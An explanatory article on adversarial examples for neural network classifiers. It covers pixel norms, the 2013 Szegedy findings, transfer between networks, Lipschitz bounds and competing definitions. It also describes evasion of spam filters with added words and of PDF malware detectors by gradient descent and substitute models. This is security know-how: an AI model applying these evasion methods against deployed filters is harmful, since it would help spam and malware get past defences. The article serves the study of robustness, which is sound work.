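# Adversarial examples and the integrity of neural network outputs

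## Classifiers, inference and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output although the right answer has not changed. In the tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When a faint, carefully computed pattern of noise is added, the network labels the picture "airliner" with 99% confidence, while a person still sees the same pig. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect for deep neural networks in December 2013.

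Adversarial examples are of scientific interest because a network can evidently be very accurate and still respond to images quite differently from people. They also matter for security, because an attacker can alter the image without touching the model. If small changes work reliably, anyone who can supply inputs to a deployed model can influence, and perhaps choose, its output. How far this argument holds depends on how a network arrives at its answer, how large a "small" change may be, and what a figure such as "95% accurate" measures.

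### Images as numbers, labels as scores

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Digital images often use 8 bits per value, giving whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The smallest step is then 1/255, about 0.004. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the format discards anything finer. A grey image h pixels high and w pixels wide becomes a vector x with h × w entries. A colour image has red, green and blue values for each pixel, so its vector is three times as long. Each image is a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and altering the image moves the point.

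Research on adversarial examples often uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, each 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The subset of ImageNet used in its annual competition has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

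A classifier is a function that takes such a vector and returns one score for each class. A neural network computes the scores in layers. In the simple form that Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, adds some further constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The most common choice of that function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. At the end stand the raw scores, one per class, which researchers call logits. A last step, the softmax function, converts the logits z₁, …, zₘ into positive numbers that add up to one:

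softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The classifier's label is the class with the largest softmax output, and that output is its softmax confidence. For example, if a network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and frogs produces the logits 5, 2 and 1 for a picture, softmax turns them into 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the answer is "cat" with 94% confidence. Swapping the first two logits changes the answer to "dog" with the same confidence. Softmax confidence depends only on how the logits compare with one another, not on whether the label is correct.

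A score of 94% means a 94% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its predictions at 94% confidence are correct 94% of the time. Neural networks tend to be more overconfident than the methods that preceded them, even though they make fewer errors, as Penso (2025) explains in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*. This is partly due to the usual training objective, which, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), pushes the predicted probabilities towards 1 without regard to the predictions that are wrong. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that vision transformers, a newer type of network, are better calibrated on familiar kinds of data than the older convolutional type.

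Overconfidence matters wherever people use the confidence score as a safety check. In medical imaging, Penso notes, a system may send low-confidence images to a physician for review. An image that the network misclassifies with high confidence skips that review. Calibration would not stop an attacker from exploiting this, because it is measured across ordinary inputs as a whole, and a calibrated model can still give a very confident wrong answer to an image made to fool it.

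### One loss, two gradients

Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong an output is. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class. For the picture above, the loss is −ln 0.936, or about 0.07, if the correct label is cat, and about 3.07 if it is dog. The loss depends on the weights θ, the image x and the correct label y, and is written L(θ, x, y).

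A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each variable, that gives how fast the loss rises or falls when that variable increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The loss depends on both the weights and the image, so it has a gradient with respect to each. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) distinguishes the two.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, ∇θL. The training program runs a batch of labelled images through the network, computes ∇θL, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving the images unchanged. It repeats this many thousands of times.

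An attacker uses the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The weights and the correct label stay fixed, so the loss is a function of the image alone, as in *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015). For a CIFAR-10 image the input gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value of each pixel. Brightening a value slightly raises the loss if its entry is positive, and darkening it slightly does so if the entry is negative. Small shifts in these directions make the correct label less probable. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in training, also computes the input gradient efficiently, as Goodfellow and colleagues remark.

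Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in the course notes *Lecture 11*, put the two problems next to each other. Writing δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original, they are:

- training: choose θ to minimise L(θ, x, y)
- attack: choose δ, from a set of permitted small changes, to maximise L(θ, x + δ, y)

The mathematics used to train a network also lets an attacker search for inputs on which it fails. Training and attack both rely on a loss that changes smoothly enough for its slopes to be useful. Computing the input gradient exactly requires the network's weights, which not every attacker has.

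Attacks with adversarial examples also happen after training. Once training ends, the developer fixes the weights and runs the model on new inputs, a phase that *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) calls inference. Filtering a message or reading a road sign with a finished model is inference, and so is processing an adversarial example. The adversarial example doesn't change the weights, so the model still gives the same answer for the next unaltered image. By contrast, corrupting the training data, which the literature calls poisoning, produces a different model.

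### Measuring the perturbation

"Small" needs a definition before anyone can test a claim about small changes. The usual tool is a norm, a rule that assigns a single size to a vector. Two norms account for much of the work on images. For a perturbation δ with n entries,

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance extended to n dimensions. The L∞ norm (pronounced "L-infinity") is the size of the largest change to any single value. An L∞ limit of 0.03 therefore lets an attacker change every value in the picture by up to 0.03.

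Take a CIFAR-10 image and change every one of its values by 8 steps out of 255, some up and some down. Each entry of δ is then plus or minus 8/255, or 0.031, so the L∞ size is 0.031. For the L2 size, square 8/255, add up 3,072 copies and take the root. That is the same as multiplying 8/255 by √3072, which is about 55.4, and the result is about 1.74. (The sum assumes that no value starts so close to 0 or 1 that the change would push it out of range.)

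Turning one black pixel of the same image white, with the rest left alone, changes three values by 1 each. The L2 size of this change is √3, about 1.73, which is practically the same as before, but its L∞ size is 1, about 32 times as large. A person would see this change as a dot and the earlier one as a faint grain over the whole picture.

The L2 size of a change also depends on how many values the image has. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L∞ size of 8/255 in any image, but the L2 size is 0.88 for an MNIST digit and about 12.2 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks. In general, the L2 size of a perturbation to an image with n values lies between its L∞ size and √n times its L∞ size, which is a wide range for large images. A statement that a network withstands changes "up to 0.5" is therefore meaningless without the norm, the dataset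 and the scale. On the raw 0-to-255 scale, the CIFAR-10 perturbation above has an L∞ size of 8 and an L2 size of about 443, though the picture is identical.

Norms are exact and easy to compute, but they do not model human vision. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can produce a large L2 distance, though hardly anyone would notice the shift. Carlini and Wagner, who also count altered pixels, write that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person, and they decline to say which is best.

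### Test accuracy and its assumption

People usually quote a classifier's test accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly in a test set not used in training. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts that the winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. The competition counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the model's five best guesses. A trained person gets about 5% wrong on the same task.

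Such a figure predicts how a classifier will perform on future inputs only if they come from the same fixed probability distribution, D, as the labelled test images, a condition that Papernot and colleagues spell out. Researchers want to know the chance that the classifier errs on a new image from D. Because D is unknown, they estimate this chance by counting errors on a finite test set drawn from it. The sampling error is small. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that with 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way.

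Dataset builders work hard to make the first half of this true. The digits in MNIST come from two American collections, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. The original plan was to train on the first and test on the second, but the employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to read. LeCun and colleagues therefore drew equally from both collections for the training set and for the test set, with no writer appearing in both sets. CIFAR-10's test set consists of 1,000 randomly selected images from each class.

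Outside such arrangements, the assumption is unreliable even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the same sources, following the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a leading ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. The more likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder. Years of tuning to the old test images is a less likely explanation, because the models kept almost exactly the same ranking and the newer ones lost less accuracy than the older ones.

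A second limitation of test accuracy matters more when an attacker deliberately departs from D. Accuracy is an average, so inputs that D almost never produces contribute almost nothing to it. A classifier can be wrong about nearly all of them and still have an accuracy close to 100%, as Papernot and colleagues observe. There are also a great many such inputs. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, each value has 17 possible settings, which gives 17³⁰⁷² different images, a number with about 3,780 digits. The test set contains only one of these images, the original, while the attacker needs to find just one other that the classifier gets wrong.

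Gomes gives figures for both kinds of measurement on CIFAR-10. Three networks with ordinary training labelled 81.5%, 93.0% and 97.5% of unaltered test images correctly. All three scored 0% against two strong attacks that could change each value by at most 8/255.

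## The 2014 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were the first to find this kind of near-total failure in deep networks. They posted their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, on 21 December 2013 and presented it at the 2014 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples", according to lecture slides by Goodfellow (2018), one of its co-authors.

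Earlier researchers had looked for meaning in single units of a network's upper layers by collecting the images that activate each unit most strongly. In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units responded most strongly to sets of images that looked just as coherent, which suggests that the layer as a whole carries the meaning.

### The smoothness assumption

By 2013 researchers commonly believed that deep networks generalised far beyond their training images. Two photographs of the same car from different angles can lie far apart in pixel space, yet a trained network may label both correctly, even if the training set contained nothing close to one of them. People who accept this usually also accept the much weaker-sounding claim that the network is right about images very close to its training images. Szegedy and colleagues stated this claim formally,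 writing that for a small enough radius ε > 0, every image x + r with ‖r‖ < ε should receive a high probability for the correct class of x.

It is reasonable to assume that a change too faint to notice won't alter how a classifier labels a picture, since such a change doesn't turn a car into something else. Many kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that compare a new input with stored training examples, rely on this assumption. Test accuracy can't confirm it, so Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to search for violations.

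### Searching for the nearest wrong image

Take an image x with m values and a wrong label l. The task is to find the smallest perturbation r that makes the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The condition x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ, known as a box constraint, keeps every pixel value between black and white so that x + r is still an image. The solution is the closest image to x that the network labels l.

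Finding it exactly is hard. The requirement f(x + r) = l either holds or fails, so it offers no slope for a program to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the loss for the label l, which changes smoothly:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

This attack lowers the loss for a wrong label chosen in advance, which steers the network towards that label. An attack that only raises the loss for the correct label succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label.

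The number c sets how heavily the minimisation penalises the size of the perturbation. If c is very large, the search leaves the image unchanged and the label stays correct. If c is close to zero, the search returns a perturbation that produces the label l but is larger than necessary. The procedure therefore repeats the minimisation for different values of c, which is called a line search, looking for the smallest perturbation that still yields l. Each minimisation uses L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the gradient is changing. This lets it take better steps than a method that follows only the current gradient.

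If the network's loss were a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the pixels, this method would find the smallest change that produces the wrong label. Because the loss isn't convex, the search can settle in a local minimum and miss a closer image that the network also misclassifies. The distances it finds are therefore upper limits on the smallest change needed. Although a failed search would not have ruled out adversarial examples, a successful one proves that they exist, because anyone can feed the altered image to the network and check the label.

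### Ostriches and digits

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every sample and every network they tried. Their best-known pictures were made to fool AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They altered randomly chosen photographs with "ostrich" as the target label, and AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich".

They measured distortion as √((r₁² + … + rₙ²)/n), the L2 size divided by √n, which makes images of different sizes comparable. Over 64 AlexNet examples it averaged 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. The attacks on Gomes's CIFAR-10 networks could change each value by up to 8 levels, roughly five times as much. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the AlexNet average is an L2 size of about 2.5.

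On MNIST they compared six classifiers. One was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, which labelled every training image correctly and misclassified 1.64% of the test set. An average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. A network with 200 units per layer required 0.065. These changes amount to about 15 grey levels, about nine times the AlexNet figure, so the word "imperceptible" fits the photographs better than the digits.

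Three of the six classifiers were linear, with no hidden layers, and they failed too, so depth was at most part of the cause. A distortion of 0.062 was enough to make the least regularised of them fail. (Regularisation here is a penalty on large weights during training.) Very heavy regularisation raised the necessary distortion to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

Random noise had far less effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, accuracy was still 51%. This noise was about sixteen times as large as the computed perturbations but reduced accuracy only half as much. Shalizi (2014), in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, written for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded that the structure of the perturbation must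 matter as well as its magnitude.

### Transfer to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested the examples made for one network on the others, because examples that fooled only one network could be accidents of its training. The 100-unit network misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for the 200-unit network, and the 200-unit network misclassified 6.6% of those made for the 100-unit network. Gaussian noise of 0.1, larger than either set of perturbations, caused no errors on these two networks.

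Some of the higher percentages are little evidence of transfer. The most heavily regularised linear classifier got 21.1% of the 100-unit network's adversarial examples wrong, but it also got 21.2% of the unaltered training images wrong.

Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised by a result from networks that had no training images in common. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. On one half they trained network A, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and network B, with layers of 123 and 456 units. On the other half they trained network C, built like A. They then computed minimal perturbations of the test images for each network and measured the error of all three networks on the perturbed images. They enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1 and measured the error again.

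| Perturbation | Error of A (first half) | Error of B (first half) | Error of C (second half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, made for A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Minimal, made for B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Minimal, made for C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, stretched to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, stretched to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, stretched to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
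| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

With minimal perturbations, transfer between the halves is weak. The blog post *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* (2016) takes the figures to mean that the examples fool the other network 5.1% to 8.2% of the time. This overstates the transfer, because the networks also misclassify 2.2% to 2.6% of images with random noise of the same size. C, for example, misclassifies 5.9% of the examples made for A, only about 3.5 percentage points more than it would with noise.

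Stretching the perturbations made for A raises C's error on those examples to 43%, while noise of equal size leaves it at 2.7%. A minimal perturbation stops just past A's decision boundary, the surface where A's label changes. C's boundary is in a slightly different place, but a longer step in the same direction often crosses it too. This is good evidence that networks trained on different images are vulnerable in some of the same directions, but weaker evidence about changes nobody can see, since the stretched distortion of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels.

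The training images also seem to matter more than the layer sizes. Stretched examples passed between A and B, which were trained on the same half of the data, caused error rates of 96% and 98%, compared with 22% to 50% between networks trained on different halves. All these results come from small, fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. The paper has no comparable transfer figures for ImageNet. Its percentages count any wrong label, so they don't measure how often the second network gives the specific label the search targeted.

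### Bounding the stretch, layer by layer

Szegedy and colleagues also tried to locate the instability inside the network. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If layer k computes φₖ, its constant is the smallest Lₖ for which

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖ for every x and r

A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies the ReLU has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the matrix's largest singular value, which is the maximum factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. The ReLU does not increase this bound, because it never moves two points further apart. The stretching factors of successive layers multiply, so a network whose K layers have constants L₁, L₂, …, L_K stretches distances by at most a factor of L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

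For AlexNet, the bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product is about 793,000, so in principle a tiny change to the photograph could grow by that factor by the time it reached the output.

That doesn't prove any such change exists. The product is an upper limit, and the network reaches it only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Shalizi adds that a Lipschitz constant is a global property, whereas adversarial examples lie next to particular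 images. A network could be very steep in some region of pixel space that no photograph comes near.

A small bound, on the other hand, would guarantee that small perturbations can't change the label. If the correct class leads every other by at least M in the logits, a perturbation has to close that gap to change the label. The difference between two logits can change by at most √2 times the L2 change in the whole output, so no perturbation with an L2 size below M/(√2 × L) can succeed, where L is the network's bound. With a margin of 10 and L = 793,000, the guarantee covers perturbations up to about 0.000009. The smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, one step in one value, is over 400 times as large, so the guarantee doesn't cover any change to such an image. To rule out perturbations of size 2.5, like those that changed the labels to "ostrich", the bound for the whole network would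 have to be about 2.8 at the same margin. AlexNet's first layer alone has a bound of 2.75.

Szegedy and colleagues pointed out this asymmetry and suggested penalising large bounds during training, an idea later work on certificates adopted. They also noted that the bounds do not explain transfer.

### A puzzle about generalisation

Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that Szegedy and colleagues were trying to interpret what deep networks had learned, not doing security research. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label because they expected that change to be informative. They thought turning one object into another would require a visible change to the background or the object's shape, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

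The 100-unit network labelled more than 98% of new digits correctly, yet it mislabelled images very close to the digits it had been trained on. As Shalizi remarked, the networks weren't overfitting in any obvious sense. Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises so well could be confused by images indistinguishable from ordinary ones. They tentatively suggested that the images a network gets wrong lie in rare but densely scattered "pockets". Researchers have since proposed rival explanations.

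"Intriguing properties of neural networks" mixed freshly computed adversarial examples into the training of a 100-unit network to make it more accurate on ordinary digits, rather than to defend it against attack. The network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight penalties alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when the training also included adversarial examples generated for the outputs of the hidden layers. The paper doesn't describe an attacker, what an attacker would want, or how one would get the network's weights.

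### Spam filters, 2004 and 2005

People who worked on spam had been thinking about attackers for a decade. In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, with a cost for each change the adversary makes to a message. Their filter was naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues called the resulting message the "minimum cost camouflage". Nine years later, Szegedy and colleagues posed the same problem for images, with a different measure of distance in place of cost.

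Dalvi and colleagues tested a spam filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. In one setting, the filter missed 94 spam messages before any tampering. It missed all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the adversary could replace up to 20 words with synonyms. A filter designed to anticipate the adversary missed 93 of the messages with added words. This result assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the filter knew the adversary's strategy. When the two sides took turns adapting, the contest never settled. The filter began to treat words that had helped spam get through as signs of spam, spammers stopped using them, and the words became useful again.

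The adversary in this game also knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek thought this unrealistic, and in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) they asked what an attacker could do by sending messages to a test account and seeing which ones got through. Their method starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes words until it has a blocked message and an accepted message that differ by a single word. For linear filters whose inputs record only whether each word is present, they proved that an attacker with a reasonable number of queries can find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes.

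In practice the disguises were better than that. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. Depending on the word list, the median disguise took 23 to 34 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 to 12 against a maximum-entropy filter, a kind of logistic regression. More than half were within 17% of the minimum. Finding them meant sending the filter many messages, with medians from about 9,000 to 261,000. These figures exclude runs in which the method never found a starting point, which made up 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the maximum-entropy filter.

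*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, reports that the maximum-entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms. But it also had more words with very large weights, which an attacker could exploit by probing the filter. In the paper's tests, an attacker with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, chosen because they are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. With test queries, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already overused that trick.

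An altered spam message fits the definition of an adversarial example well, except that it can look different from the original as long as it still sells the product. The message is still spam, but the filter classifies it as legitimate.

### Malware in PDF files

These attacks exploited linear filters, which give each word a fixed weight, so the attacker only has to find useful words. Around 2010 many researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov devised the most aggressive attack they could, and only 0.025% of the samples got past a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files. But Biggio and Roli judged that this attack suited linear classifiers. A fair test needed an attack designed for non-linear classifiers, which can be built using the gradient of the classifier's score.

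Šrndić and Laskov were themselves among the co-authors of the paper that carried this out, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Let g(x) be a score that is positive for files the detector calls malicious and negative for those it calls legitimate. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

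where d measures the amount of change and d_max is the attacker's budget. The algorithm takes small steps down the gradient of g. Whenever a step exceeds the budget, it moves back to the nearest permitted point, and it stops when further steps bring no improvement.

The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors represented each file by its counts of about 100 structural keywords. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues let the attacker only add keywords, up to 50 in total. They set every detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files and measured how much malware got through.

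A linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary, almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most helpful weight, usually one called /Linearized, until it reached the maximum count, then moved on to the next. An SVM with a curved boundary was harder to evade. Small neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust still, largely because their score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files. This gave the search a direction to follow across the flat regions, and the networks became much easier to evade.

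They also tested an attacker who knows the keywords and the type of classifier but not its weights or training data. This attacker collects 100 files, labels them using the target detector, trains a substitute on those labels and attacks the substitute. Without the resemblance term, evasion was only slightly less likely than with full knowledge. Biggio and Roli describe this as the first demonstration of transfer, though between classifiers of the same type.

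Biggio and colleagues' result looks much stronger than the 5.9% on MNIST, partly because the two groups had different aims. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and minimised the change, while Biggio and colleagues fixed the permitted change and pushed the score as far as possible, because a file that only just crosses the boundary is caught once someone slightly adjusts the detector's threshold. In Biggio and Roli's view, minimal perturbations are a good way to study a network's sensitivity, but a security test should assume an attacker who uses all of the permitted change. The jump from 5.9% to 43% when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their perturbations supports this view.

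Biggio and Roli have an interest in who came first, but Goodfellow, who worked on the other paper, also calls the two discoveries concurrent. His 2016 slides credit Biggio with fooling neural networks and Szegedy with fooling ImageNet classifiers imperceptibly. That division is fair, because the PDF detectors used only about a hundred keyword counts, while a famous image classifier unexpectedly mistook an apparently unchanged photograph for an ostrich.

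The 2014 paper, with its images misclassified as ostriches, got most of the attention, and for a while the older work remained little known outside computer security. In November 2014, Shalizi suggested that someone should try to construct adversarial examples for a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had done the year before. ICLR (2024) made the 2014 paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

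## What counts as an adversarial example

Both research groups assumed that their changes to the input did not change the right answer. A doctored PDF file was still malicious, and a school bus under a faint pattern of noise was still a school bus. Anyone can check this for a single picture by looking. An attack program that produces thousands of altered images needs a formal test of success, and researchers have used at least three.

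### Three definitions

Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one, and write h for the model's label and c for the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare h(x′) with:

- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the model's label is no longer what it was
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the label differs from the truth about the original
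- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the label is wrong for the altered input itself

Suppose the original is a handwritten 3. The table shows which outcomes are adversarial examples under each definition.

| Network's label for the original 3 | What the altered image really shows | Network's label for the altered image | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
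| 3 | 3 | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | no | no | yes |

The definitions agree on the textbook case, where the network labeled the original 3 correctly, the altered digit is still a 3, and the network now labels it 5. In other cases, they can give odd results. The prediction-change definition, for example, counts an alteration that corrects the network's mistake as an adversarial example. It also counts one that turns the 3 into a 5, even though the new label is correct.

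The three definitions are equivalent under two assumptions. If the model labelled the original correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. If the alteration didn't change the true label, then c(x) = c(x′), and corrupted instance and error region are the same test. Both assumptions hold for a correctly classified photograph with a change that nobody can see, which is why much of the literature doesn't need to choose a definition.

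The choice of definition can greatly change how many features an attacker has to flip on average. Diochnos and colleagues show this with simple rules over yes-or-no features, each present with probability one half. For example, an input might be truly positive when features 1 and 2 are both present, while the model has learned to require all of features 1 to 20.

The prediction-change definition makes this very bad model look robust. Changing its prediction takes about 10 flips on average, because the model almost always predicts "negative" and about half of its 20 features are missing. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the average is about 7.75, because a quarter of inputs are truly positive and the model already gets nearly all of those wrong. Under the error-region definition, it is about 1, because the attacker only has to supply whichever of features 1 and 2 are missing, which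 makes the input truly positive while the model still predicts "negative".

The opposite problem arises with a perfect classifier, where h equals c everywhere. No alteration can make it err, yet under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions it has adversarial examples wherever a small change turns one class into another. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition. A stricter hybrid requires the model's label for x′ to differ from both c(x) and c(x′). This is always true in the everyday case, where the model is wrong and the right answer has not changed.

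### The norm budget as a stand-in

The error-region definition is hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing c(x′). Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the source of this label a labelling oracle. For pictures, the oracle is a group of people, who can't be asked about every candidate an attack program tries.

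With a norm budget, researchers don't have to determine the true label of each perturbed input, because they assume that every input within distance ε of x has the same true label as x. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) presents a definition of this kind as standard, in which the attacker wants a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for which the network's label for x + δ is not the correct label of x. This is the corrupted-instance definition with a size limit that is meant to keep the true label unchanged.

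Goodfellow and colleagues justified one such limit by arguing that a sensible classifier should ignore any change too fine for the camera or file format to record. But that argument covers only changes smaller than one grey level. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is eight levels, and the limit for MNIST is often 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 77 levels. At those sizes, the assumption that the object is unchanged rests on people having looked at the pictures and seen the same objects.

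A norm bound excludes some harmless changes because they are large. If a handwritten 1 is a black stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, moving it one pixel sideways adds ink to 20 pixels and removes it from 20 others. The change has an L2 size of √40, or about 6.3, and an L∞ size of 1, the largest possible. Rotating a digit slightly has a similar effect along its edges. The altered digits are still plainly the same digits, but they lie outside any budget in common use, so a network that withstands every perturbation within the budget may still get them wrong.

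The assumption also fails because small changes can alter an image's correct label. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. That change has an L2 size of at most √20, about 4.5, which is less than that of the one-pixel shift. An L2 budget large enough to include the shifted 1 would therefore also include changes that turn a 3 into a 5.

A better measure of distance would help, but no one can yet construct a fully adequate one. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input of the same class as x is closer to x than every input of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying inputs perfectly, because anyone who had one could label each new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

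### When the truth changes and the label does not

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) described how an attacker could exploit the second failure. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input altered so that its true label changes while the model's label stays the same. It is an error only under the error-region definition. It is not an adversarial example in the everyday sense, because the right answer has changed, but the model's label is just as wrong.

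Tramèr and colleagues built such examples for MNIST. Their program takes a digit, finds the training image of a different class that matches it most closely after small shifts and rotations, and copies over as much of the difference as a limit on the change to each pixel allows. One of the researchers also made 50 by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, 21% of the program's attacks and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. With a limit of 0.4, 37% and 88% did. None of the untouched digits changed label.

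They then tested a network with a certificate, a mathematical proof that for 87% of test digits no perturbation within 0.4 could change the network's label. On the 50 handmade examples, its labels agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct and the network did keep its label, but in most of these cases people no longer saw the original digit.

Networks trained to resist norm-bounded attacks did worse here than an ordinary network. On the successful examples with a budget of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained against perturbations of that size never agreed with them. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend across a series of networks trained against increasingly large budgets. The trend is also to be expected, because a network that gives one label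 to everything within 0.3 of a digit must be wrong wherever the true class changes inside that region.

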